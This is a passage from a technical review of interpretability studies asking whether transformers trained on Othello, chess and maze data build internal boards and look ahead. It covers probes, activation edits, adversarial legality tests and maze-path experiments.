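The merging cannot be complete, though. Vafa and colleagues also retrained the transformer to judge from each record whether the board held more black or more white discs. It was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for a transformer trained on the same task from random weights. The count includes discs that don't affect the next move, so next-move training must have given the transformer either useful information about those discs or a good starting point for learning it.

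### Can an opponent force an illegal move?

A search needs correct boards for the particular lines it examines, which high average accuracy on ordinary games doesn't guarantee. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for lines on which chess models fail. They call a model sound if the move it rates most probable is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample is enough to show that a model is unsound.

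In their method, an adversary plays White and the model plays Black. The adversary makes only legal moves, but picks those that make an illegal reply more likely. In the strongest version, it tries every legal move $a$ after the record $s$, runs the model on each result, and chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa),$$

where $W$ gives the set of legal moves and $M$ the model's probability for a move. The attack succeeds if the model then plays an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over.

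Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers of 86 million parameters each, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training objectives. Three of the sets contained random legal games. The other three contained strong human games, games by the chess engine Stockfish, and 16 million human games from Lichess. They played 1,000 games against each model, each starting from a different ten-move opening in that model's training data.

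None of the models was sound. A model trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games played legal moves 99.86 percent of the time on ordinary test games, but the strongest attack succeeded against it in 97 percent of games. About half of those successes occurred because the model wrongly predicted an ending.

These two figures conflict less than they seem to. The attack on this model lasted about 50 moves on average, or 25 turns for White. If White has about 30 legal moves each turn, the adversary examines about 750 positions per game. At 1.4 errors per thousand positions, it would find about one error per game even if the errors were scattered at random. The attack therefore shows that a search can easily find errors, not that the model is usually wrong about the board.

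Larger training sets consistently made the models harder to beat. Among the models trained by next-token prediction, the one trained on Lichess games was the most robust, failing in about 39 percent of games against the strongest attack. Its advantage shrank when Balogh and Jelasity began the games with random legal moves instead of openings from the training data. The table shows how often this model failed against three opponents.

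| Opening | Strongest attack | Random legal moves | Moves that mislead the board probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from the training data | 39% | 11% | 6% |
| 20 random moves | 67% | 24% | 8% |
| 40 random moves | 79% | 36% | 15% |
| 60 random moves | 86% | 50% | 25% |

The model seems to have steered games towards familiar positions, where its predictions are reliable. This resembles the championship Othello network's failure after detours, but this model learned from 16 million games, so a small training set doesn't fully explain the failures of models trained on human play.

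Another training objective taught the models to assign equal probability to every legal move instead of predicting the recorded one. On the largest random set, this extended the average game under the strongest attack from about 51 moves to 81, although the model still failed in 99 percent of games. Many of these models broke down after 150 moves, the length of the longest game in training. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models have no abstract board independent of the length of the record. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 models learn a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors beyond that length. Versions built on the LLaMA architecture, which encodes positions differently, could still predict legal moves past that point.

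The types of error suggest that a wrong board is only part of the problem. A model that tries to move a piece from an empty square, or to move one of its opponent's pieces, clearly has the board wrong. More common errors included jumping over another piece and choosing a piece that could not move, for example because it could not block a check. A model can make these mistakes even with the right board if it has learned a rule incorrectly, and either fault would ruin a simulation.

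### Do the chess models use the board that a probe finds?

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether a linear board probe helps explain the causes of these errors. One of their adversaries chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. It caused errors in the probe's board but was a weak attack on the model. Against some models, it did worse than a nominal opponent that played the model's preferred legal moves for White.

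They then trained models to predict both the next token and the board. On the two largest sets of games, the probe became almost perfectly accurate, but the models were hardly any sounder. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the strongest attack succeeded 97.6 percent of the time with this extra training and 97.2 percent without it.

In a third test, they calculated which small change in the activations would most affect the probe's error and which would most affect the next-token error. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model. Finally, they checked the illegal moves that the attack on the probe had caused. For the model trained on 10 million random games, only 14 percent of these moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read.

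Balogh and Jelasity conclude from these results that the board in the probe has at most a limited causal connection with the model's predictions. That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, because all of their probes read the output of the last layer. After that, no layers remain that could use the board, and the only step left turns activations into move probabilities. The successful edits to Othello-GPT changed its board earlier, when later layers could still respond to it. If the network had already used the board and still retained the information, we would expect nearly perpendicular directions at the last layer.

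The other results have a similar limitation. If the model makes an illegal move when its board is correct, it may be ignoring the board or applying the rules wrongly. The extra training made the board easy to read at the end of the network but did not improve the moves, so probe accuracy is not a reliable measure of rule-following. No experiment edited the board in earlier layers, so we don't know whether those layers use it.

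### From boards to transitions

Simulation also needs a rule that turns one board into the next. *From States to Dynamics* examined this in the Othello-GPT network trained on random games. The study collected 1,000 moves that each flipped exactly one disc, paired each with another legal move from the same position that left that disc unflipped, and compared the probe's readings after the two moves.

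The probe assigned the disc to a different owner after the move that captured it than after the other move. The two readings differed by an average of 14 logits (the scores that a probe converts into probabilities), which is very large. Because the two records differ only in the last move, this shows that Othello-GPT updates its board according to the particular move it has just received. The probe cannot be relying on a general feature of the position.

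The network's activations also contain information about whether a move breaks the rules. The researchers replaced one move in randomly generated legal games with an illegal one, which either landed on an occupied square, trapped no disc, or would have been legal only for the other player. A linear probe on the activations at that move distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89 percent accuracy. Another probe, which also identified the broken rule, was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

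A cruder method needed no labelled examples of illegal moves. The researchers measured how far the activations travelled from one move to the next,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert,$$

where $z_t$ is the residual stream after the sixth layer at move $t$. They compared each distance with the usual one for that stage of a game and looked for a change in the few moves before and after $t$. Given one legal and one illegal move, this method picked out the illegal one about 68 percent of the time. Measuring the distance between the features of a sparse autoencoder raised this to 75 percent.

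These experiments add evidence about changes between boards, but every change they examine follows a move in the input. The researchers leave causal tests to future work. Nanda and colleagues had already shown that Othello-GPT's predictions depend on which discs the latest move flipped. To simulate moves, the network would also have to update the board for a move that nobody has played, and no experiment described here tests that.

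### What the probes and edits still establish

Critics of the automaton tests could fairly reply that probes and edits work on ordinary games, as they did when researchers changed single discs in Othello-GPT. The test results support this for the network trained on random games, which treated different move sequences leading to the same board as equivalent and kept making legal moves after detours.

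The inductive bias results are also compatible with the edits, because the two methods measure different things. A network can compute a board to predict moves and still use other features when it learns arbitrary labels from 100 examples. It can also treat two boards alike at one move and distinguish them later, since the earlier moves remain in its input and it can work out a disc's colour when that starts to matter. A network simulating moves within a single forward pass would have less opportunity to correct its board this way.

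A probe can be highly accurate on a model trained on human play even though the model's board or rules fail in unusual positions, because researchers usually measure accuracy on new games from the same source as the training data. The studies directly conflict only over whether chess models use their internal boards at all. Karvonen's edits to such models suggest that they do, and this is stronger evidence than a comparison of directions at the last layer.

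The network trained on random Othello games represents the board reliably, but it didn't need to evaluate future moves to predict random ones. Evaluating future moves would help a model predict human games, but models trained on those games represent the board and rules most reliably in the kinds of lines that people play. A search must also examine moves that good players reject, which lead to less familiar positions.

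These errors may affect short look-ahead less than long simulations. In the knight sacrifice that Leela solved, the result depends on the squares around the king and the rook's route to h4, so misplacing a pawn on the other side of the board would probably not matter. A network could follow such a line with a partly inaccurate board, or recognise it without updating the whole board after each move.

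## Do chess transformers trained on recorded games look ahead?

No published study seems to test directly whether chess transformers trained on recorded games look ahead. Researchers have found representations of the board and estimates of the players' skill inside these models, and have measured how well the models play. But nobody appears to have tested them with the experiments that found representations of future moves in Leela. The available evidence is indirect, and comes from the models' playing strength and from related models that learned an engine's moves instead of people's.

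### Winning games by predicting characters

Karvonen trained two models on Lichess games, one with 8 layers and one with 16. They process a game one character at a time, so the move Nf3 takes three separate predictions. A program supplies the game so far, and the model plays by continuing the text. The table shows how the models did against Stockfish at level 0, its weakest setting (roughly 1300 Elo), and how well linear probes could read the board from their activations.

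| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Win rate against Stockfish level 0 | 46% | 64% |
| Squares that the probes classified correctly | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In a sample of 100 games, every one had diverged from all the games in the training data by the tenth turn, so the models did not win by repeating memorized games.

Karvonen also tested whether the models use the internal board that the probes read. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen chose a piece the model was about to move, deleted it from the model's internal board without changing the game text, and sampled five moves. Without this edit, only 40.5 percent of the 16-layer model's moves were legal on a board missing that piece, mostly because the model still moved it. With the edit, 92.0 percent were legal. For the 8-layer model, the share rose from 41.0 to 90.4 percent. The edits were imperfect, and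 in one example they also made the model's representation of other pawns less distinct.

So these models represent the current board and rely on it, but there is less sign of a separate stage in which they work out what happens next. The deeper model's board becomes about as accurate as the shallower model's only at the twelfth layer, whereas the shallower model gets there by about the sixth. If the deeper model finished its board as early as possible and then calculated, it should also get there by about the sixth layer, with ten layers left over. Karvonen, in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, took this as a sign that the network computes many things in parallel. Look-ahead could still begin from a partly computed board, but researchers have no obvious group of layers in which to search for it.

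### Estimating how well the players play

A model that predicts human moves can reduce its loss by inferring who is playing. As a made-up example, suppose half the players in a set of games find a certain sacrifice 60 percent of the time, and the other half find it 10 percent of the time. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, its best prediction is 35 percent. If it can identify the group from earlier moves, it can predict 60 or 10 percent as appropriate. This reduces its average loss from 0.65 to 0.50 nats, counting all other moves as a single outcome. The model can achieve this reduction without working out why the sacrifice succeeds.

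Karvonen found that the models estimate players' skill. One probe predicted White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35, with an average error of 150 points. The same probe on a random network had an average error of 215 points, which is not much worse, because most players in the data have similar ratings. A second probe classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5 percent of the time on the 16-layer model and 88.6 percent on the 8-layer model, compared with about 70 percent on random networks.

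To change the estimate, Karvonen averaged the activations separately across 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, then subtracted the weak-player average from the strong-player average. Adding this skill vector to the residual stream should make the model predict the moves of a stronger player. Karvonen derived a second skill vector from the probe's weights. The table gives win rates against Stockfish level 0 across 5,000 games.

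| Model and starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The largest gain, a factor of 2.6, came after 20 random moves. One explanation is that such a game looks like one between very weak players, so the model continues it with weak moves, and the vector counteracts the model's low estimate of the players' skill.

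Playing strength is hard to interpret. The same 16-layer network won anywhere from 6 to 72 percent of its games, depending on the opening moves and on one added vector. A low win rate may only reflect imitation of a poor player, rather than the limits of what the network can compute. A higher win rate after adding the vector is also ambiguous, because the vector may only shift probability towards moves that strong players tend to like.

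If the network looks ahead at all, its estimate of a player's skill might still control how much the result affects its prediction, since stronger players calculate more. The skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, and Karvonen suggests that the network first computes a range of possible moves and then uses the skill estimate to choose among them. Nobody has tested this suggestion, and the process it describes would not require the network to represent any move after the current one.

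### Playing better than the people in the records

A model that plays better than everyone whose games it learned from is not necessarily planning, even though it cannot have copied that strength from any one player. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained such models and explained their strength without reference to planning.

They trained character-level transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games from 2023, and limited each training set to players below a certain rating. They then varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. In its usual form, a temperature $\tau$ changes the probability $p(m)$ of a move to

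$$p_\tau(m) = \frac{p(m)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{m'} p(m')^{1/\tau}} .$$

Suppose that players choose the best move in some position 40 percent of the time and divide the rest evenly among six different mistakes. A model that predicts this perfectly and samples at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40 percent of the time. The rate rises to 73 percent at temperature 0.5 and approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches 0. Low temperature therefore works like a majority vote, because it keeps what the players have in common and removes mistakes that only some of them make.

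Zhang and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of this setting, a model that perfectly imitates a group of players cannot beat the best of them at temperature 1, because its expected result is the average of theirs. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. They estimated these ratings from 300 games per model against three levels of Stockfish, which they had first calibrated on Lichess.

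In 100 games by the model with the lowest limit, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was over 5 points in some positions and small in many others. The model's moves matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent. We would expect this pattern if the lower temperature mostly helps the model avoid occasional blunders.

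None of this requires look-ahead. The vote works whether each player calculated or moved by habit, and it works for any model that predicts the players' choices well enough. Zhang and colleagues likewise say they have evidence that errors are removed, but none of new abstract reasoning. The result doesn't rule out look-ahead either, because most middlegame positions are new to the model and some internal calculation might help it predict what people would play there.

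The vote helps only if players make different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, a low temperature makes the model repeat it every time. To measure diversity, Zhang and colleagues took positions with more than 100 recorded moves and calculated how evenly players had spread their choices over the legal moves. Choices were spread most evenly in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least evenly in the games of players rated up to 1500. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the model trained on the 1500 set failed to play better than the players in its data.

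That explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. The measure covers mostly openings and some endgames, because other positions rarely repeat. Alternatively, a network of this size, trained this way, may reach its limit near a rating of 1500 whatever games it learns from. Karvonen's larger model, which has the same number of parameters, also played below the average rating of 1690 in its training data.

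### Learning from an engine's moves

Much stronger chess transformers learn from an engine. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish label positions from 10 million Lichess games. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a version of this data with about 528 million labels. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, and the move with the highest score became the label. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so each label took around 1.5 seconds of calculation.

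A network that learns these labels differs from a game-record transformer in several ways, and in some of them it resembles Leela.

| | Models trained on PGN | Models trained on engine labels | Leela's policy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The moves so far | The current board, as a line of text | The current board, one position per square |
| Target | The next character of a human game | Stockfish's best move | How often Leela's own search visited each move |
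| Source of the positions | Human games | Human games | Self-play |
| Can errors on later moves shape the present computation? | Yes | No | No |

The training target matters most here, because Stockfish searches in every position to choose its best move, while human players don't always do so. Training on Stockfish's moves therefore rewards a network more strongly for reproducing the results of look-ahead than training on PGN games does. Evidence of look-ahead in a network trained on Stockfish's moves would not show that next-token prediction is enough to produce it.

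According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026), the same agent from Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2895 against people in Lichess blitz games but 2299 in a tournament of engines. The paper also says that the agent chooses a move by evaluating the position after each legal move. A program outside the network therefore does one move of look-ahead, so the rating does not measure what a single forward pass can do.

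Mészáros and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter network on the single-move labels after removing every position in which one side had, for example, three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones. The critic who doubted Leela's look-ahead had argued for tests of this kind, which use positions unlike those in the training data.

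| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with sets of pieces absent from training | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Chess960 starting positions, with the back-row pieces shuffled | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The low figure for shuffled starting positions is partly an artefact, since many first moves are about equally good. The boards full of knights are more informative. On those boards, nine in ten of the network's moves were legal, but its move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8 percent of the time. The network's ability to make legal moves evidently carried over to strange boards much better than its ability to pick good ones.

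Results in full games were similar. Against five weakened levels of Stockfish, the network finished third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no other pieces, it finished last behind five levels of a related engine. An engine that searches loses less strength from an unfamiliar starting position, because it can work out the consequences of moves in positions it has never seen.

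These results count against a general calculating procedure, but they are weaker evidence against limited look-ahead. A network that looked two or three moves ahead would still have to evaluate the resulting position, and it could do that badly on a board with 15 knights. The success on puzzles with an extra queen is also ambiguous, because the squares around the king may resemble positions from the training games closely enough for the network to succeed without looking ahead. Mészáros and colleagues measured only the network's moves and did not examine its activations.

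### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

Researchers usually look for look-ahead in puzzles, but Miłosz and colleagues found that puzzle accuracy and playing strength can diverge widely. They started with BT4, the Leela network in which Lin and colleagues had traced separate pathways for candidate moves, and trained it further in games against itself without a search program. They rewarded it for winning, so it learned to choose good moves in a single forward pass instead of imitating a search.

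One version of this training raised accuracy on 100,000 Lichess puzzles from 93.85 to 94.87 percent and the rating by about 12 points. Miłosz and colleagues also trained a control network on puzzles alone. Its accuracy rose much further, to 96.80 percent, but its rating fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original network. One likely reason is that every puzzle contains a winning move, so a network trained only on puzzles will play for a win in ordinary positions where none is available.

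Training on self-play games did not seem to give the network new solutions. In 71 percent of the puzzles that the original network failed, the right move was already its second choice, and the additional successes came from puzzles like these. Training recovered none of the solutions to which the original network had given a probability below about 5 percent. This fits the finding by Sandmann and his colleagues that a related Leela network often computes a winning move and then drops it.

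Puzzle accuracy can therefore change because the network re-ranks moves it had already identified. To find out whether the network looks ahead, researchers have to examine its activations.

### A model trained to draw one move

The closest thing to such a test outside Leela's family uses images. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) started with an existing image-editing diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They trained it further on pictures of Lichess puzzles. Given a picture of the board, the model has to reproduce it with the best move's starting square marked in blue and its target square in red. The largest version found the best move in 56.0 percent of new puzzles, compared with 18.6 percent for copying the move from the most similar training position.

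The model's training target is the first move of an engine-checked solution rather than the next token, so the model belongs with those trained on engine labels. Its training image shows only its own move, but Razlighi and colleagues asked whether it also represents the opponent's reply and its own follow-up.

For each square of the board, they trained a linear probe on the activations for that part of the picture to estimate whether the square belonged to the future move. They left out the squares of any earlier move in the line, because otherwise a probe could succeed by finding the painted marks. They scored the probe by average precision, which is 100 if the right squares always rank first.

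| Input to the probe | Opponent's reply | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| The current board | 32.1 | 38.0 |
| The current board and the correct first move | 40.9 | 41.4 |
| Activations before the chess training | 39.2 | 39.0 |
| Activations after the chess training | 47.8 | 47.1 |

The second and third rows show how much a probe can guess from the position alone, which accounts for most of the final score. The rest is about 7 points for the reply and 6 for the follow-up, well outside the margin of error. Probes read both moves best halfway through the network, at the first denoising step.

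A linear probe on the board is a better baseline than the network with random weights used for Leela's probe, but it cannot combine facts such as "this bishop is pinned" and "that pawn is its only defender". A model that learns to choose good moves will compute many such combinations for the current position, and a linear probe on its activations can use them to predict the reply. The gain of 6 or 7 points could therefore come from information about future moves or from a richer description of the current board.

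Razlighi and colleagues report no intervention on these representations. Their causal tests on the image model changed its input by removing or moving one piece, and they used Stockfish to check whether the best move had changed. When the best move stayed the same, the model kept its move 82.3 percent of the time. When the best move changed, the model kept its old move 35.3 percent of the time and found the new best move 39.5 percent of the time. The model's choice clearly depends on pieces that matter, but the same would be true of a good pattern-matcher.

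### A future that the model draws and may not use

A second model in the same work generates a short video showing its move, the resulting board, the opponent's reply and so on. A researcher can therefore experiment on the continuation itself by overwriting the opponent's reply while the model is still generating the video.

Training a model on a puzzle's whole line, rather than only the first move, improved its choice of first move. With a million training puzzles, accuracy was 41.7 percent for the whole line and 33.7 percent for the first move alone. Razlighi and colleagues tested whether the model uses the continuation to choose its first move. When they forced the reply to be either a refutation of the model's move or a harmless one, the first move changed in only 0.8 percent of 1,000 puzzles. They conclude that the continuation helps during training but that the model does not use it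 when choosing the first move.

One weakness of the experiment is that the overwritten frames still showed the model's first move on the board, which may have encouraged the model to draw that move again. The experiment also left open whether the model had worked out a reply internally before any of the reply appeared in the picture.

Another measurement suggests that the model chooses a move first and then generates a future that suits it. After a correct first move, the reply it generated for the opponent was the best one 51.4 percent of the time. After a wrong first move, this fell to 28.6 percent, and the generated reply tended to make the mistake look good. If the model had used the reply to check its move, it should have found more of the replies that refuted its mistakes. A probe on a model like this could read a future move accurately even though that move had no influence on the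 choice.

A PGN file contains the continuation of a game, but a next-token model predicts each later move only after receiving the earlier ones. Razlighi and colleagues tested something similar by presenting the moves of each line as separate examples. With 80,000 lines and the same amount of computation, this gave a first-move accuracy of 6.3 percent, compared with 11.0 percent for learning whole lines together. With 2.3 times as much training, it reached 12.0 percent. Separate examples worked but needed more training, so a game-record transformer that doesn't look ahead may not have trained for long enough. The comparison is loose, because a game-record transformer can learn to compute information at one move that helps it predict later ones (pre-caching), which isn't possible when each move is a separate picture.

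### What the missing test would need

Karvonen's early 2024 list of ideas for further work began with looking for an internal tree search, in which the model considers its own moves and then the opponent's replies. The models, games and code are public, but no published study seems to have applied activation patching or a future-move probe to a chess model trained on PGN. The method used on Leela would need several changes to work on such a model.

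An experimenter can alter Leela's input by moving a single pawn. A PGN model receives only moves, so the two boards being compared have to come from two legal game records. For example, Black might play a6 in one record and h6 in the other, with every other move the same. Both records have the same number of characters, so later moves occupy the same positions in the sequence, and the boards differ only in where two pawns stand. A pair is useful if this difference decides whether a sacrifice works but hardly affects the prediction of a much smaller model. Two records that reach the same board through a different order of moves would make a good control. If a patch between them changes the choice of move, the patch has transferred something about the record rather than the board.

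The model must also be likely to play the sacrifice. Few puzzles met that condition even for Leela, and fewer would for a model that plays at 1300 to 1500 Elo. Some of that model's failures would come from imitating players who miss the move. Choosing game records with strong play before the sacrifice, or adding the skill vector, would reduce this problem.

It is also less clear where to patch a PGN model. Leela has a residual stream for every square, but a PGN model has one for every character, with the whole board represented along directions within it. A patch would have to replace only the part of the stream that carries the future move. The experiment would also have to patch at earlier characters, because the model could have computed the sacrifice while processing the opponent's last move. It should measure the effect on the first character of the move as well as the later ones, because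 an initial "N" already limits the move to a knight.

To find where a chess transformer represents a future move, a probe would read the activations just before the model moves and predict the target square of the follow-up move, excluding the squares of earlier moves. It should beat probes that receive the true board and the correct first move, including a nonlinear probe that can combine facts about several pieces. A better comparison would be a chess model trained on random legal games, such as those of Balogh and Jelasity, because its training doesn't reward learning which moves are good. If a probe predicts follow-up moves equally well from both models, the information probably comes from the present board.

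The last step is to change the model's representation of the future move. If the model uses that move to choose its first one, then in a position like the knight sacrifice, weakening the direction for the rook's move to h4 should make the sacrifice less probable and leave unrelated moves alone. Strengthening it in a position where the sacrifice fails should make the sacrifice more probable. The board probe should decode the same board before and after, and changes of equal size in other directions should have less effect. The reverse experiment changes the model's preferred first move and checks whether the represented follow-up changes. If it does, but changing the follow-up never affects the first move, then the model is like the earlier one that represents a future to fit the move it has already chosen.

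A positive result in one of Karvonen's models would be strong evidence that predicting the text of human games can produce look-ahead, since these models learned from nothing else. The skill vector could then help test whether the model has learned that better players calculate more. If it has, disturbing the future move should have a larger effect when the vector is added than when it is subtracted.

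## What do maze-solving transformers work out before the first step?

Researchers testing a chess transformer for look-ahead have to search for positions where the right move depends on a later one. In a maze, the right choice at every fork on the way to the goal depends on what comes later. The network has the whole maze in its input, so it could work out the route in advance.

### A maze as a sequence of tokens

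Each cell in this 3×3 maze has its row and column as its label, and each line is an open connection. The path starts at (1,0), and the goal is (0,2).

```
(0,0)--(0,1)  (0,2)
  |      |      |
(1,0)  (1,1)  (1,2)
  |             |
(2,0)--(2,1)--(2,2)
```

In the format that Ivanitskiy and colleagues used, the maze becomes a sequence with four parts.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Connections, in random order | (2,1)–(2,2); (0,0)–(1,0); (1,2)–(0,2); (0,1)–(1,1); (2,0)–(1,0); (0,0)–(0,1); (2,2)–(1,2); (2,1)–(2,0); |
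| Start | (1,0) |
| Goal | (0,2) |
| Path | (1,0) (2,0) (2,1) (2,2) (1,2) (0,2) |

Each cell is one token, and each connection takes four tokens: a cell, a connecting symbol, the other cell and a semicolon. Special markers separate the parts of the sequence. The path begins by repeating the start cell, so the first real choice is the next cell.

In this maze, the only fork on the route is at the start, where the network has to choose between going up to (0,0) and down to (2,0). Only the downward branch reaches the goal, in five steps. The upward branch first moves closer to the goal and passes through (0,1), right beside it, but a wall separates that cell from the goal at (0,2), and the branch ends at (1,1). The right first step therefore depends on connections in other parts of the maze.

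The remaining steps are much easier. Once the network has (2,0) in its input, each cell on the route has only one connection that the path has not used, so the network can look up these connections one at a time. It needs the goal only to determine when to stop.

### How often the first step was right

Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied two models closely. They trained the smaller one, which has six layers, on 3 million mazes without forks, where no cell connects to more than two others. They trained the larger one, which has 12 layers, on 5 million mazes with forks, where exactly one route joins any two cells. The table shows how both models did on new 6×6 mazes.

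| | Smaller model, corridors | Smaller model, branching mazes | Larger model, branching mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole path correct | 38.3% | 24.2% | 82.4% |
| Path ends at the goal | 87.1% | 94.5% | 99.2% |
| First step correct | 71.5% | 67.2% | 86.7% |
| Random step in mid-path correct | 97.3% | 92.2% | 99.2% |

When the models predicted single steps, their input included the correct path up to that point. When they produced whole paths, they often reached the goal by going through walls. At least 15 percent of the larger model's paths did this.

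The larger model chose the first step much more accurately than random guessing would. A branching maze of 36 cells has 35 connections, so a cell has just under two openings on average. If the start is equally likely to be any cell, picking one of its openings at random would be right slightly more than half the time. A preference for the opening that points towards the goal might explain part of the model's advantage, but the example shows how such a preference can fail. On 7×7 mazes, which were larger than the dense mazes in its training data, the model got only 60.2 percent of first steps right.

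The smaller model's result on corridors is more surprising, because the only choice in a corridor is which way to leave the start, and some starts have only one opening. After training on 3 million such mazes, the model still chose correctly only 71.5 percent of the time. One possible reason is that its training also penalised errors in predicting the randomly ordered connections, while the larger model learned only from the path. Another is that a corridor offers too few choices to learn from. The number of choices matters a great deal in a related task.

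### A map in the activations

Ivanitskiy and colleagues then tested whether the models' activations represented the maze. For each side of every cell, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream to predict whether there was a wall. They took the activations at the marker that opens the path, which is the last token before the model starts to produce the path.

In the larger model, probes could reconstruct most of the maze from a single vector of 256 numbers at this marker. They worked best after the second of the 12 layers and less well later. In a wider set of models, those that solved mazes well and had probe accuracies above 90 percent also had their highest accuracy at the second or third layer. Probe accuracy slightly overstates how much of the maze the vector encodes, since the outer walls are always there and a probe can get them right without using the vector.

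Tests of copies saved during training also showed that the larger model's map became easier for probes to read in the same periods in which its performance on new mazes improved most sharply. The smaller model never developed a clear linear map. Across the wider set of models, some solved mazes well without a map that the probes could read, but the best model had one.

This is only a correlation. A readable map could help a model generalise, or both could result from successful training. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the evidence as suggestive but incomplete. They also found an attention head in the smaller model that consistently attends to cells one step from the current one. This would help the model follow a corridor but not choose which way to set off.

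### Adding and removing connections

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, tested whether such models use their maps. They trained two six-layer transformers, Stan and Terry, with about 19 million parameters each, on mazes without loops. Stan solved 96.6 percent of mazes and Terry 94.3 percent. Stan learns its position vectors, as GPT-2 does, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which can work better on sequences longer than those in training.

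Both models start to build the map in their first layer. At the semicolon after each connection, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's attend to the tokens one and three places back, which are the two cells that the connection joins. In Stan, one of these heads mostly handles cells whose row and column numbers add up to an even number, and the other two mostly handle cells with an odd sum. Of any two neighbouring cells, one has an even sum and the other an odd sum, so together the heads can collect both cells of every connection.

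Spies and his colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the first layer and looked for features that showed whether a given connection was present. Terry had a single feature for each connection. Stan used a combination of two, one specific to the connection and one that was active for connections in general. The researchers suspect this combination explains why earlier attempts to edit maze models through linear probes failed, since moving the activations along a probe's direction would also have disturbed the general feature.

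The autoencoder's features matched the attention heads' behavior. When the researchers replaced a head's output at the semicolon after a connection with its average from mazes without that connection, the corresponding feature changed. In Stan, the size of the change also followed the division between even and odd cells.

They added a connection by setting its feature to a high value at every semicolon, and removed one by setting the feature to zero. They tested each connection on 200 mazes, checking whether the model behaved as if it were in the altered maze. Adding connections worked better than removing them. In Stan, 35 percent of additions worked and no removals did.

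Stan's failed removals are not good evidence of a difference, though. To test a removal, the researchers had to give Stan a maze with one more connection than any in its training data, and Stan could not handle inputs that long, just as the GPT-2 chess models could not handle very long games. Stan could sometimes use an extra connection when the researchers added it to the activations rather than to the input.

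The evidence for the difference therefore comes from Terry. Spies and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on signs that a connection is present than on their absence. Another possible reason is that removing a connection still leaves its two cells in the input, so later layers might recover it from there, whereas nothing in the input contradicts an added connection.

### Does the map contain the route?

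These edits show that the models use an internal map of the maze. Neither study looked for the later cells of the path in the activations before the first step, so the edits don't show that the models have worked out the route by then.

The Stan model gets the whole path right in 96.6 percent of mazes, so it must get the first step right at least that often. To do so, it must use information about distant parts of the maze. It might trace a path from the start, trace one back from the goal, or record which cells lie behind each opening without working out their order.

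The same edits could provide a sharper test. In the 3×3 maze, adding a connection between (0,1) and (0,2) creates an upper route of only three steps, so the right first step changes from (2,0) to (0,0). The new connection is used only in the third step. If the model then changed its first step, that choice would clearly depend on a connection further along the route. Some of the successful edits probably changed the first step, but the reported success rates do not separate them from edits that changed only later steps. Even a clear result would not show whether the model represented the cells in between.

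### A simpler task that next-token training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that looks easier than a maze. In a path-star graph, several separate arms of equal length lead away from a central node. The start is always the centre, and the goal is at the end of one arm. For example, a graph might have these two arms:

7 → 12 → 40 → 3

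7 → 55 → 8 → 91

The network receives the six arrows in random order, along with the start, 7, and the goal, 91. It has to output 7, 55, 8, 91. The numbers are different in every graph, so the network cannot succeed by memorising them. It can find the right first step, 55, without exploring both arms if it follows the arrows backwards from the goal, because only one arrow leads to 91, from 8, and only one leads to 8, from 55.

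Next-token training gives the network an easier way to predict most of the answer. During training, the input for each prediction contains the correct earlier steps, a method called teacher forcing. To predict 8, the network only has to find the arrow that starts at 55, and to predict 91, the arrow that starts at 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from its trainer.

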